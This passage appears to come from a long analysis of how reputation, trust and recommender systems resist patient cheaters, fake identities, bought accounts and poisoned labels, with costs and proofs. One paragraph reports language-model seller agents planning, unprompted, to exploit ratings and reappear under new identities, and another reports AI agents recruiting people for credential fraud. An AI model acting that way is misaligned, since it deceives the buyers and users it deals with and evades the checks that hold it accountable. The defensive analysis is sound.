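A strict weighted vote doesn't explain a figure that high. In a fully connected group of six, each honest agent hears from four other honest agents and one attacker. If the honest agents each got eight of the ten test questions right, their combined weight is 4 × 0.64 = 2.56, against 1 for the attacker, so the right answer would win. Either the honest agents did much worse than that in the warm-up, or the model tended to follow whichever agent had the highest score.

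Random checks after the warm-up restored much of the protection, cutting the attacker's success from 61% to 8% with Qwen3-235B and from 95% to 15% with GPT-OSS-120B. But with three of the five models, the attacker still did better than against a group with no trust scores. A designer who expects patient attackers might therefore do better without a warm-up. Abedini and colleagues argue that random checks alone leave no warm-up to exploit, but they did not report testing this against the patient attacker. With MiniMax-M2.5, the checks alone made even the simpler attack more successful.

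Abedini and colleagues call their adaptive attacker a worst case because, unlike a real attacker, it knows which questions belong to the warm-up. But a real attacker can make up for much of that ignorance by being patient. The example account's owner would pass any warm-up shorter than 50 weeks without knowing there was one.

Random checks would be a more serious obstacle. If an expert reviewed a random fifth of the account's labels, the chance of missing all 20 false ones would be about 1%. On average, four false labels would get through before the expert caught one. If the owner submitted only four false labels a week, there would be a 41% chance that all four would go unreviewed in the first week. The expert would have to review about 44 of the account's 220 labels, and a similar share of everyone else's.

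The checks in the experiment also covered only the answer each agent gave before the discussion began. An attacker that first answered correctly and then argued for a wrong answer would keep a perfect score. Abedini and colleagues mention that the checks could also miss an attacker who wants to influence only decisions of a kind the test questions do not cover. The example account's owner is such an attacker, and could label every other kind of message correctly for as long as the checks continued.

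## Sellers who cash in, leave and return under a new name

An oscillating attacker keeps one identity and has to repair its record after each betrayal, but an online seller can abandon a bad record and register under a new name. This may take a few minutes, and other traders cannot tell a returning cheat from a genuine newcomer.

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied how the ability to return under a new name affects everyone else. They recount how an impostor deceived an online support group of about 400 parents of premature babies for months. Afterwards the members agreed to supply proof that they were parents, and the suspicion put some newcomers off. Friedman and Resnick proved that a community where new names are free cannot avoid some harm of this kind.

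### Why newcomers have to pay

In the model, members of a large community meet in random pairs once per period, and each cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gains 2 and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. After every period, a fraction α of the members leave for reasons unrelated to the game, and the same number join. Everyone can see the history of each name but not who is using it.

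When names are permanent, a simple rule keeps everyone cooperating: members cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who followed the rule last time, and cheat anyone who broke it. The rule fails if members can change names freely, because a member can cheat, collect the extra payoff of 1 and return as a newcomer with whom everyone cooperates.

The members could instead punish collectively, by all refusing to cooperate once anyone has cheated. This deters cheating in theory, but a single member who cheated out of malice or by accident would end cooperation for good. Shorter punishments don't solve the problem in a large community, where somebody makes a mistake in almost every period.

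Friedman and Resnick's solution is for newcomers to "pay their dues". Newcomers cooperate, but established members sometimes cheat them, just often enough to deter anyone from starting again under a new name.

Suppose a tenth of the members leave each period, so that the average member stays for ten periods. Established members then have to cheat in about 58% of their meetings with newcomers. A newcomer earns about −0.05 on average in the first period, while an established member earns 1.06 per period. A member who cheats gains 1 immediately but has a 90% chance of still being there next period and being 1.11 worse off as a newcomer, so the expected loss cancels the gain. The average payoff per period across all members falls from 1 to 0.947.

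If a fraction α of members leaves each period, the community loses a share α/(2 − α) of what full cooperation would bring. This is 0.5% if one member in a hundred leaves each period, and 11% if one in five does. Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement does noticeably better when the community is large and people make occasional mistakes. Established members must be better off than newcomers, or they would cheat and return under a new name. Letting them exploit newcomers creates this difference with the least loss to the community, because part of what a newcomer loses goes to another member. Starting newcomers on small deals also creates a difference, but nobody receives the value of the larger deals that don't take place.

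Real communities impose dues on newcomers by giving them worse terms than established members. On eBay, a seller might ship goods to an established buyer immediately but wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (2026) describes a current example on exploit.in, an underground forum where vendors sell a service that hides malicious software from antivirus programs. Buyers there are wary of vendors with neither a reputation nor a deposit, so new vendors offer discounts and free trials in exchange for reviews. One vendor offered three free jobs, but only to customers with a reputation score of at least 15.

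Dues deter cheating only when the gain from it is modest. In the example with ten-period stays, membership is worth about 10 in total, so nobody would join if the dues exceeded that. Dues can therefore deter a betrayal worth up to about 9, but not one worth 50. The model also leaves out sellers who cheat because they are about to quit, since its members never know in advance when they will leave.

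### Entry fees and one name per person

A fee for each new name can replace the dues. In the same example, a fee of 1.11 would be enough, and the community would lose nothing overall if it shared the money among its members.

An entry fee is hard to set because people value money differently. Friedman and Resnick consider a community in which money matters a hundred times less to rich members than to poor ones. The fee would have to be about 111 to stop a rich member from cheating and then paying again to rejoin. But membership is worth only about 10 to a poor member, who would stay away. Likewise, a fee high enough to deter an attacker with a budget would keep out the honest volunteers whom a filter depends on.

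Friedman and Resnick propose "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers. An intermediary checks each person's identity and certifies only one pseudonym for them in each community. It uses a blind signature, a cryptographic technique that works like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, so that the signature transfers to the letter but the signer never reads it. The intermediary can therefore refuse to certify a second pseudonym without knowing the first.

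People could still join under ordinary names, but other members would refuse to cooperate with them, so honest people would choose permanent ones. Cooperation then returns to its full level without dues or fees, whether members are rich or poor. The scheme relies on people not selling or lending their one identity.

### What eBay sellers' records look like at the end

*The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortacsu, 2004), a working paper on eBay whose final version appeared in 2010, provides evidence on how real sellers leave. Cabral and Hortacsu combined price data with the feedback histories of individual sellers of goods such as laptops, collectible coins and Beanie Babies.

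After a first negative rating, a typical seller's sales went from growing by 5% a week to shrinking by 8% a week. At those rates, a seller with 100 sales a week would have about 122 four weeks later without the bad rating and 72 with it. The second negative rating arrived 25% faster than the first, and later ones reduced sales much less. Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave, and sellers received more negative feedback just before leaving than their lifetime average.

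The last finding looks like cashing in by sellers who had already decided to quit, but failing businesses would produce the same pattern, since a seller who is ill or short of money ships late, annoys customers and then closes. Cabral and Hortacsu's model also includes a gradual version of cashing in, in which a seller with one bad rating has less reputation left to protect and so makes less effort.

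Sellers' final ratings can look bad even when nobody's behaviour has changed. Suppose that every seller gets negative ratings on a constant 2% of sales, and has a 25% chance of quitting after a negative rating but a 0.5% chance after any other. About half of all final ratings will then be negative, 25 times the normal rate, only because bad ratings drive sellers away.

Sales records could help distinguish sellers who are cashing in from those whose businesses are failing. A seller who is cashing in has reason to take as many orders as possible in the last weeks, preferably for expensive goods, and deliver none. A failing business is more likely to lose orders first and deliver some of the remaining ones late. Average ratings before exit cannot show this difference, so the eBay result is consistent with deliberate cashing-in but doesn't show how common it is. A filter's operator faces the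 same uncertainty when a volunteer's accuracy drops shortly before the volunteer disappears.

Cabral and Hortacsu also argue that some sellers "buy" a reputation by collecting good feedback as buyers before they start to sell. Paying promptly for a few cheap items is easier than delivering expensive ones, so this route lends itself to stake mismatch. Building a reputation may not take many deals. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, used eBay data and a survey to estimate how fast buyers learn about sellers. After 25 transactions, the chance of correctly predicting a seller's type was above 95%. This helps buyers judge sellers whose quality stays the same, but a seller who plans to deliver 25 parcels and then stop would look like a good one.

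### Simple cheats against five trust systems

Kerr and Cohen tested deliberate cheating directly, in a simulated market with 100 buyers and 750 sellers. A third of the sellers were honest, a third cheated at random in half their sales, and a third followed a cheating strategy. Each simulation used one of five published trust systems:

- *Tran and Cohen*: buyers learn only from their own purchases.
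- *Beta*: buyers pool their reports, and the system counts each seller's honest and dishonest sales.
- *TRAVOS*: buyers rely on their own experience if they have enough of it, and otherwise on other buyers' reports, weighted by how accurate each reporter has been.
- *Yu and Singh*: buyers consult their own experience first and then ask their contacts, and the system distinguishes an unknown seller from a dishonest one.
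- *Basic Trunits*: sellers must stake units of trust on every sale, in proportion to its price. They gain units if they deliver and lose the stake if they don't.

The table shows the average profit of a cheating seller as a percentage of an honest seller's, over the second half of a 1,000-day simulation. Values above 100 mean that cheating was more profitable than honesty.

| Trust system | Random cheating | Honest for 45 days, cheat for 15, new account | Always cheat, then new account | Honest on small sales, cheat on large ones | Several strategies at once |
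|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Cohen | 122 | 139 | 5,573 | 146 | 6,765 |
| Beta | 63 | 59 | 229 | 126 | 288 |
| TRAVOS | 58 | 74 | 310 | 225 | 613 |
| Yu and Singh | 82 | 270 | 263 | 200 | 723 |
| Basic Trunits | 0 | 101 | 292 | 35 | 578 |

Four of the five systems made honesty more profitable than random cheating, the usual test. None made it more profitable than cheating every customer and repeatedly opening new accounts. Sellers who did this could earn more from fewer sales because they shipped nothing and kept the full price, while honest sellers kept a quarter of it as profit. Under Beta, sellers who always cheated sold 57% as much as honest ones and made more than twice the profit.

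Selling honestly for 45 days before cheating earned less than cheating constantly under four of the systems, and about the same under Yu and Singh's. Where a new name is free, building trust first may be wasted effort. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the advantage of constant cheating, because the constant cheats advertised every product in the market, including those they couldn't supply. That made it harder for buyers to find honest sellers, and a seller who intends to deliver can't do the same.

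Beta and TRAVOS withstood the patient routine after its first cycle. By then buyers had shared enough reports to know some reliable sellers, and they preferred these to strangers, which imposed a mild form of dues on newcomers. Pooling reports helped less against stake mismatch because both systems ignore the size of a sale. TRAVOS did worse than Beta here, apparently because buyers who had good experiences with a seller stopped listening to other buyers' warnings.

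Basic Trunits resisted stake mismatch because a large sale required a large stake. It also held each stake until the buyer had reported back, so a seller couldn't use the same trust for dozens of sales during the scoring delay. But it gave every new account some free units, so a cheat could spend those, abandon the account and collect another set.

A cheating seller did not need to know which system a market used. In the last column, sellers ran different strategies on separate accounts at the same time, and the strategies that failed only left some accounts without customers.

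Kerr and Cohen gave the defences some advantages. Buyers always reported honestly, and Kerr and Cohen did not look for the most profitable settings for the cheats. But two thirds of the sellers were dishonest in some way, and honest sellers regularly left and were replaced by unknown ones, which made good sellers harder to find than they might be in a healthier market.

### Deposits that do not depend on a future

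Seventeen years later, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, looked for the same weaknesses in a market where the language model GPT-4o played all the buyers and sellers. Nobody told the sellers to exploit the rating system. The researchers questioned the sellers about their plans, which are weaker evidence than completed sales. All the sellers planned to exploit the end of the game, 63% planned to return under a new identity, 23% planned to exploit stake mismatch and 16% planned to exploit the delay in ratings.

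Lei and colleagues also let sellers back a claim with a deposit. In their market, a seller earned $4 on a good product and $6 by passing off a poor one as good. A cheating seller who had staked $8 lost the stake if the buyer successfully challenged the claim, for a net loss of $2. If the probability of such a challenge is p, a cheating seller expects to earn 6 − 8p dollars, which is less than the honest $4 once p exceeds 25%.

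With deposits available, the average number of fraudulent sales per simulation fell from 46 to 14, and buyers' total gains nearly doubled. But when the researchers sent the sellers messages about a price war, fraud was about as common with deposits as without them.

Friedman and Resnick had mentioned such a bond as an alternative to entry fees, but noted that some authority has to decide who has misbehaved. The bond works as well in a seller's last week as in the first, because the seller's money is already at risk. A filter could use bonds only for labels that it can check afterwards, and few volunteers would stake money on whether a joke is offensive.

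### What an identity costs

Most platforms check that a new user is genuine by texting a code to a phone number. Vendors with large banks of SIM cards sell access to numbers that can receive these codes. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025) introduced an index that tracks the daily price of one verification across 197 countries and more than 500 platforms.

The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025. A verification cost $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in the United Kingdom, but $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers face photo ID rules. Across all countries, it averaged $0.10 for X, $0.12 for Amazon and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

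These verifications don't always work. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and more than 90% of the time with another. A customer who had to pay for the failures would spend almost five times the list price at the first vendor, still a very small amount. In Friedman and Resnick's terms, the entry fee for a new name is usually well under a dollar. The Japanese price is 19 times the American one, so regulation can raise the fee considerably and still leave it small.

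A verification is only one step in creating an account, and finished accounts cost more. In August 2026 the security company DomainTools surveyed websites that sell them (*SecuritySnack*, 2026). One shop charged $9 for a new X account and $20 for an old one, or $95 for five old ones. Some sellers open accounts and leave them idle for months so that they pass filters aimed at new users, while others steal existing accounts. DomainTools considers theft the most likely source of old Reddit accounts with high "karma", a score that normally takes years of participation to earn.

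Beluri, Stivala and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts*, collected 38,253 offers from 11 marketplaces between February and June 2024. The median asking price was $14 for a Facebook account, $17 for X, $298 for Instagram and $759 for YouTube, though buyers may actually pay different amounts. Of the accounts the researchers could inspect, more than 70% dated from the previous three and a half years. Buyers often pay for followers rather than age.

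A rule of one identity per person makes fake accounts harder to create, but people will sell their identities. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examined a marketplace where AI agents can offer people money for small jobs. Eight of the offers involved account or credential fraud and paid a median of $13 per person, and one of them sought 100 people. Four others offered a median of $60 an hour for someone to act under their own identity on another party's behalf. The sample is tiny, but it suggests what it would cost to get round Friedman and Resnick's intermediary, which can verify that a real person applied for a pseudonym but not who will use it.

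### A record that changes hands

A trust score belongs to an account, and every system so far treats an account's history as the history of one person. When an account is sold, its new user is not the person who built that history, but the record doesn't show the change.

In *Chameleon Channels*, Cuevas, Horta Ribeiro and Christin (2025) monitored 4,641 YouTube channels advertised for sale on the marketplace Fameswap between October 2024 and March 2025. A channel's owner can change its name, description and all its videos, but the channel keeps its permanent identification code and its subscribers. The researchers counted a channel as repurposed if its new name and description had no recognisable connection with the old ones. One channel that had offered entertaining facts to 1.19 million subscribers became a political news channel.

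Of the channels that changed identity after going on sale, 53% later published material on subjects that YouTube's policies regulate because they are prone to abuse, such as finance and politics. Most were not suspended, and overall they gained subscribers. In a separate sample of 1.4 million channels, Cuevas and colleagues estimate that about 0.25% changed identity within three months. Some of these changes may not have involved a sale, and a channel about politics is not necessarily harmful. But human subscribers don't seem to leave when a channel changes completely, and a score that adds up past ratings won't reflect the change either.

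Friedman and Resnick mention a model by the economist Steven Tadelis in which sellers can privately sell their name when they retire. A damaged name sells for less, so sellers have a reason to treat even their last few customers well. But the buyer may be planning to use the name's good reputation to cheat customers.

*Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) suggests looking for a sudden break in behaviour, such as six years of posts about a hobby followed by six weeks of coordinated political messages, but the study did not test this. DomainTools recommends watching for a login from a new region on an unfamiliar device, followed immediately by a new recovery e-mail address. Honest people also move house and replace their phones, so a filter might temporarily reduce the account's weight instead of closing it.

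Neither clue would help much if someone bought the example account in week 50 and was careful about the login. As with a stolen account, the 20 false labels would be the first departure from its past record.

### Replacing the example account

If the operator discovers the 20 false labels and bans the example account, the owner has several ways to get another account that can do the same thing.

If the filter gives new accounts full weight, the owner can return under a new name for $0.26, the price of a US phone verification. If it ignores accounts until they have 200 correct labels over 50 weeks, the owner also has to do that work again. At 20 seconds per label, the work takes about 67 minutes, so with the owner's time at $15 an hour, returning costs roughly $17 including the verification.

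| Way of replacing the account | Cost | Wait before the next attack |
|---|---|---|
| New account, if newcomers have full weight | $0.26 | None |
| New account and 200 correct labels | $17 | 50 weeks |
| The same, but paying a real person $13 to open the account | $30 | 50 weeks |
| Starting one new account every week | $17 per attack | One week, after the first 50 |
| Buying an old account, at the price of an old X account | $20 | None |

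The long wait is a bigger obstacle than the money, but it affects only an owner who waits for a ban before opening the next account. An owner who opens a new account every week will have 50 in preparation at any time, with one ready to attack each week. This takes 200 correct labels a week, or a little over an hour of work. A limit on accounts per person would interfere with this plan if the operator could tell which accounts belonged to the same person.

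Buying an account avoids the work and the wait. The $20 price is a guess, since there may be no market in accounts for a particular filter, but anyone who prepares accounts in bulk could sell them for little more than the $17 each one costs. Such a market would also weaken long punishments such as TrustGuard's pessimistic average, because the owner of a punished account could buy another for $20 instead of waiting.

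The operator could demand a longer record, but honest newcomers would have to supply it too. If a typical volunteer stays for two years, ignoring the first 50 weeks already discards almost half of all volunteer labels. An attacker's correct labels cost about 8 cents each. Making one attack cost $1,000 would require a record of 12,000 correct labels, which would take 58 years at four a week.

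## Recommender systems in which influence must be earned

An attacker can easily build a long record out of labels the filter doesn't need. Researchers have made influence harder for attackers to gain in recommender systems, which use people's ratings to predict what others will like. In some designs, a rater gains influence only by making the predictions more accurate.

By 2007 people were selling votes on Digg, a website that recommended news stories its readers had voted for. In *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, Resnick and Sami (2008) cite this trade as a reason for their design, the Influence Limiter, first published in 2007. It caps the total harm an attacker can do, no matter how long the attacker waits or how few of the other raters are honest.

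### Credit for improving a prediction

The Influence Limiter works on top of an ordinary recommender and keeps a credit balance, R, for every rater. It measures each rater's effect on the predictions for one user, the target. A group that gets the same recommendations, such as the users of a shared filter, can count as a single target.

1. Every rater starts with a credit of c/n. Here n is the number of fake identities that the operator wants to withstand, and c is the total harm that the operator will accept from all of them together.
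2. When someone rates an item, the recommender works out the prediction p that it would make if it used the rating in full. The limiter moves the existing prediction, q, only part of the way there:

   new prediction = (1 − w)q + wp, where w is R or 1, whichever is smaller

3. When the target later reveals the right answer, y, the limiter compares the two errors and updates the credit:

   new R = R + w × [(q − y)² − (p − y)²]

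A rating that would have reduced the squared error adds to the rater's credit, and one that would have increased it uses credit up.

Suppose that good items have the value 1 and bad ones 0. The recommender predicts 0.5 before a certain rater rates an item, and a "good" rating from this rater would raise the prediction to 0.9 if it counted at full strength. The rater starts with a credit of 0.1, is right twice and then lies.

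| Round | Influence (w) | Rating | Truth | New prediction | Change in squared error | New credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | Good | Good | 0.540 | −0.038 | 0.124 |
| 2 | 0.124 | Good | Good | 0.550 | −0.047 | 0.154 |
| 3 | 0.154 | Good | Bad | 0.562 | +0.065 | 0.068 |

Over the three rounds, the rater has still reduced the total error by 0.020 but has less influence than at the start. While the rater's credit is below 1, each correct rating in this example multiplies it by 1.24 and each false one by 0.44, so the rater needs about four correct ratings to offset one false one.

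### Why patience gains nothing by this measure

Credit can never fall below zero, because one rating can lower it by at most w, and w is never more than R. The squared error of the limited prediction is also never larger than the value used in the credit update, because the squared error of a blend of two predictions is at most the same blend of their squared errors. A rater's total reduction in error is therefore at least the change in that rater's credit. Since credit starts at c/n and cannot fall below zero, a rater can add at most c/n to the total error.

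One identity can therefore never do more than c/n of net harm, and n identities can never do more than c. A patient attacker can do a great deal of harm, but only after doing nearly as much good. Sobel's enemy adviser waits for a decision important enough to outweigh all the good advice given before it. The limiter rules out such a decision by limiting the harm a betrayal can do according to the value of the past help.

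Suppose the example account's 200 honest labels cut the filter's total error by 2.0, and each false label, at full strength, moves a prediction from 0.5 to 0.9 in the wrong direction. The false labels can then add at most 2.0 + c/n to the error, or 2.1 if c/n is 0.1. If the filter learns the truth after each false label, the first three add 1.67. That uses up most of the account's credit, so the other 17 add only 0.34 in total.

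The owner would also struggle to earn 2.0 with easy labels. When the filter is already 98% sure that a message is safe, a correct label that raises this to 99% reduces the squared error by 0.0003. The owner would earn at most 0.06 from two hundred such labels.

Selling the account doesn't break the limit, since the buyer gets only the credit that the seller earned. A thief who uses an honest rater's credit also keeps the account's lifetime harm within c/n, but the filter would have had the honest labels anyway, so all the harm the thief does is a net loss. An operator could reduce that loss by capping credit at 1, because credit above 1 doesn't make any single rating more influential. The example account could then add no more than 1.0 to the error, however long its record. However, the cap would leave honest raters with less credit in reserve when they make several mistakes in a row.

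According to Resnick and Sami, anyone who wants more influence also does best by being honest. Morris's advisers, by contrast, sometimes gained credibility by giving advice they believed was wrong.

### The price that honest raters pay

A limiter that restricts newcomers' influence also discards some of the useful information in honest newcomers' ratings. The table assumes that c is 1 and that the rater from the example is always right. It shows how many ratings this person must give before their ratings count in full, and how much error reduction is lost in the meantime.

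| Fake identities planned for (n) | Starting credit | Correct ratings needed | Error reduction missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 11 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 33 | 6.3 |
| 100,000 | 0.00001 | 54 | 11.5 |

Each hundredfold increase in the number of fake identities raises each honest rater's loss by about 5 units, because credit grows by a constant factor rather than a constant amount. Resnick and Sami proved that the loss per honest rater is at most a constant multiple of log(n/c). Raters who make mistakes take longer to gain full influence. One who is right 90% of the time typically needs about 21 ratings to get there from a credit of 0.1.

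They also proved that no method can avoid this loss. Any recommender that limits the total harm from n identities to c must, in the worst case, discard on the order of log(n/c) information from every genuine rater. The proof uses attackers who guess at random. If each item is like a coin toss, one guesser in 1,024 will get ten in a row right, and among a million guessers about one will get 20 right. A recommender that must be safe against a million guessers therefore can't fully trust anyone after ten correct ratings, or trust them much even after 20, so an honest expert with the same record has to wait too.

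If the number of identities is unbounded, log(n/c) is also unbounded. A recommender that is safe against unlimited identities must therefore discard all information from genuine raters, which makes it useless. The operator has to choose a finite n, and an attacker who can afford more identities will exceed that limit. If c is 1 and n is 10,000, each new account brings a credit of 0.0001. At $0.26 per American phone verification, one unit of harm through new accounts alone would cost at least $2,600. The attacker's cost grows in proportion to n, while the honest raters' loss grows only logarithmically.

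### DSybil and votes that nobody needed

*DSybil* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2009) assumes an attacker who can keep creating identities forever. The system suits sites like Digg, and also file-sharing networks where people vote on whether a file is genuine. Each item is either good or bad for a particular user, called Alice, and people vote only for items they consider good.

They reject trial periods because a patient attacker can wait until the trial ends. The system also ignores votes from identities on trial, so the attacker's correct votes during that time don't help Alice.

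DSybil starts every identity with no trust and follows these rules (with the settings that Yu and colleagues recommend, and a threshold of 1):

1. If the voters for some item have a combined trust of at least 1, recommend that item. If no item qualifies, recommend one at random.
2. If a random choice turns out to be good, divide half a unit of trust equally among those of its voters who have none, then double the trust of everyone who voted for it.
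3. If an item turns out to be bad, halve the trust of everyone who voted for it.
4. If an item that had already reached the threshold turns out to be good, change nothing.

Rule 4 deals with patient attackers. A vote for an item that trusted voters already support earns the attacker no trust, because Alice would have chosen that item anyway. Yu and colleagues show that if every correct vote earned trust, M fake identities could vote for good items until each had a trust of 1. Each could then trick Alice once, for a total of about M bad items.

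With rule 4, the expected number of bad items that Alice ever consumes is on the order of D log M, where M is the largest number of fake identities voting on any one item. Honest people who share Alice's taste are called guides, and D is the smallest number of guides whose votes together cover a large share of the good items, such as 60%.

The logarithm comes from the doubling. A guide who first gets trust along with a crowd of fake voters receives a tiny share of the half unit. That guide needs at most 12 doublings to reach the maximum trust if an item has a thousand voters, and 36 if it has ten billion. Once the guides have enough trust, Alice rarely needs random choices, and attackers can gain trust only from those. Each good random choice gives them at most 1.5 units, and they lose at least half a unit for each bad item they push over the threshold, so one good random choice can enable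 at most three such deceptions. Yu and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can achieve a loss of a lower order under the same assumptions.

This doesn't contradict Resnick and Sami's impossibility result, because DSybil depends on several restrictions:

- The number of identities can grow without limit over time, but no more than M of them may vote on the same item. If M were unlimited, the loss would be too.
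- A few guides must share Alice's taste almost exactly, and must vote on most of the good items.
- A reasonable share of items must be good, or random choices would seldom find one.
- Alice must report whether each item was good.

Yu and colleagues would limit M by making each identity solve a one-minute computing puzzle every week once an item had attracted about a billion votes. They estimate that casting ten billion fake votes on one item would then take roughly a million hijacked computers. Even a large error in this estimate would have little effect, since a thousandfold increase in M requires only ten more doublings per guide.

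The second restriction is more fragile. In a year of Digg data, with 44.7 million votes by almost 500,000 users, Yu and colleagues found that fewer than five guides could cover 60% of the stories, even if only 1% of users shared Alice's taste. If everybody had voted equally often, covering them would have taken at least 240 guides. DSybil therefore works because a few people vote far more than others. It doesn't depend on particular individuals, since the number of guides needed stayed around five when Yu and colleagues removed the 100 heaviest voters. They calculated that about 12% of recommendations would be bad under the worst attack with ten billion fake voters per item, and about 4% if Alice had used the system for a month before the attack began.

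In DSybil an account's trust always stays below 2, so the example account would gain very little from its 50 weeks of work. If each "safe" label counts as a vote for a message, the account could push one abusive message over the threshold by itself in week 51. Alice's complaint would halve its trust to less than 1, and the other 19 false labels would then need support from other accounts.

### Learning from people who never meet

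The Influence Limiter and DSybil need the same raters to help the same target repeatedly, but in a large marketplace a buyer may never see advice from the same person twice. In *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, Christiano (2016) proposed a protocol that pools everyone's experience and proved that it works even if a large majority of users are malicious.

In each period a user gets an opportunity to deal with a resource, such as a merchant or a film, and accepts or refuses. Accepting brings a payoff between −1 and 1, and refusing brings 0. The 2014 version of Christiano's paper describes a central planner that keeps a table with a probability P for every possible pair. All the probabilities start at 1, so at first everyone accepts everything. After each payoff, a learning algorithm chooses two numbers for each pair, a "cut" C and a "join" J, and the planner updates the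 table:

new P = P − C × P + J × (1 − P)

With P at 0.8, C at 0.1 and J at 0.02, the probability falls to 0.724. The algorithm chooses cuts and joins for many pairs at once by looking for groups whose members do well with each other and badly with outsiders. One buyer's bad experience with a merchant can therefore protect another buyer who has never dealt with that merchant.

The protocol limits how far the honest users' total payoff can fall below what they would have earned if they had known from the start whom to deal with. In the 2014 version, each malicious user widens this gap by at most on the order of k^(2/3), where k is the number of interactions per user, regardless of the community's size. The guarantee holds for every group of honest users at the same time, so people with incompatible tastes can share one system.

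Ignoring the constant factor, k^(2/3) is 100 after 1,000 interactions per user and 10,000 after a million. An attacker can therefore do more harm by staying longer, but the harm per interaction falls. Christiano also proved that no protocol can keep the harm per malicious user below the order of √k, because payoffs are too noisy to identify them sooner.

These limits are loose for small numbers of interactions. If only a tenth of the users are honest, the losses caused by everyone else are divided among them, and the bound on each honest user's average loss is ten times k^(2/3). After 1,000 interactions that is 1,000, the most a user could have earned, so the bound doesn't yet guarantee anything. For the example account, k is 220 and k^(2/3) is about 36, so all 20 false labels in the attack fit within the limit.

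| | Influence Limiter | DSybil | Christiano's protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of harm | Squared error of a prediction | One bad item consumed | Payoff lost |
| Limit on harm | c for n identities together | Order of D log M for each user | Order of k^(2/3) for each malicious user |
| Effect of a longer campaign | None | More harm only if guides leave and new ones must earn trust | More harm in total, but less per interaction |
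| What the operator must restrict | Total number of fake identities | Fake votes on any one item | Share of users who are malicious |

Christiano lists further limitations. The protocol only filters proposals from others and doesn't look for the best option. Users have to count a good film as a loss if they would otherwise have watched a great one. The calculations run centrally, and honest users may sometimes gain by departing from the rules.

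### Truth that arrives late

All three proofs assume that the system learns the result of one decision before making the next. In the Influence Limiter, if the example account has a credit of 2.1 and the filter checks nothing until the end of week 51, all 20 false labels take effect at full strength. At 0.56 each, they add 11.2 to the error, more than five times the supposed limit. In DSybil, the account could push all 20 abusive messages over the threshold before Alice complained about any of them. Christiano's protocol handles only one interaction at a time, so a merchant who takes a thousand orders before the first parcel is due faces the same probabilities for all of them.

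An operator could repair the Influence Limiter by setting aside, for each label, the most credit the account could lose on it, and returning that credit only after a check. The 20 false labels would then have to share 2.1 units of influence, however long the checks took. Basic Trunits, a trust system in Kerr and Cohen's market simulations, held sellers' stakes in a similar way. But the repair would tie up honest raters' credit too. If checks took three months, a volunteer who started with 0.1 would have to wait that long to learn whether the first few labels had earned anything.

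The limiter can score a rating only if the target eventually judges the item. If an attacker gives a good film a low rating, the target may never watch it, so nobody discovers the harm. Resnick and Sami list this selection bias as one of the unsolved problems. It matters less for the example account, whose false labels let abuse through to people who can complain. An account that marked harmless messages as unsafe would be harder to catch, because nobody would see the blocked messages.

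Where the truth comes from matters as much as when it arrives. Alice can decide for herself whether she enjoyed a story, but a filter that treats the majority view of its labellers as the truth lets attackers earn credit by agreeing with each other. For a language model's free-form answers, there may be no agreed truth at all.

### Harm on a different scale

Limits on net harm also require the system to measure harm and benefit on one scale, and that scale has to match what people care about. Squared error treats all messages alike. Suppose that missing a threat of violence does 100 times as much damage as misjudging an ordinary insult. The example account could earn its 2.0 units on insults and use them on threats, doing as much damage as 200 units of error on insults while staying within the Influence Limiter's limit.

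If the operator knows the stakes, the limiter can weight errors accordingly, counting errors on threats in full and errors on insults at one hundredth. The 200 labels would then earn 0.02 instead of 2.0, and the proof would still hold. The method fails when the operator misjudges the stakes, and an attacker has a strong incentive to look for such a mistake.

DSybil does not adjust for how much harm a bad item does. It counts a dull news story and a file containing a virus as one bad item each, so a bound of 50 bad items could mean 50 wasted minutes or 50 infected computers. Christiano's protocol can represent stakes through the payoffs, but its bound on losses is proportional to the largest payoff anyone might receive. If one fraud in the market can cost $10,000 and most purchases gain the buyer $5, the allowance for each malicious user is a multiple of $10,000, and the guarantee does little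 to limit losses on ordinary purchases.

In *With a Little Help From My Friends*, De Toni, Consonni and colleagues (2026) show how much a single measure can mislead. They attacked a type of video recommender that uses "Not Interested" reports to guarantee a limit on unwanted videos. The system estimates the risk that a viewer will reject each video and removes those above a threshold. It sets the threshold so that the average share of rejected videos among past users stays below a target.

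Attackers who report harmless, low-risk videos raise the measured average rate of unwanted videos, so the system filters everyone's feed more strictly. Suppose the system aims to keep that average at or below 5%, and 1% of users reject everything they see. Those users account for one percentage point of the 5%, so unwanted videos can make up at most about 4% of everyone else's feed. This strengthens the safety guarantee for other users but makes their feeds worse, because the system replaces the filtered videos with ones they have already watched. In one test, up to 80% of recommendations were repeats.

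De Toni and colleagues ran their simulations on data from Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. In the simulations, a coordinated 1% of users, about 40 people, could reduce the quality of other users' rankings by up to 20%. Genuine reports are so rare, at about 0.002% of videos, that a small group can outnumber them. If 1% of users report 1% of what they see, they generate five times as many reports as all the honest users.

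The largest losses required attackers to know the system's hidden risk scores. In a test where 0.2% of users each reported a tenth of their videos, quality fell by about 10% when the attackers knew the scores and by about 2% when they chose videos by number of likes. The attackers also couldn't suppress a chosen category of video, because the system counts rejected videos regardless of subject.

These attackers didn't need a track record, because the system gave everyone's reports equal weight. But an influence limit that scored users by the share of unwanted videos in other people's feeds would not have stopped them. Their reports lowered that share, so they would have earned more influence with every round. De Toni and colleagues instead proposed a separate threshold for each user, so that people's reports mainly affect their own feeds, and found that this reduced the damage.

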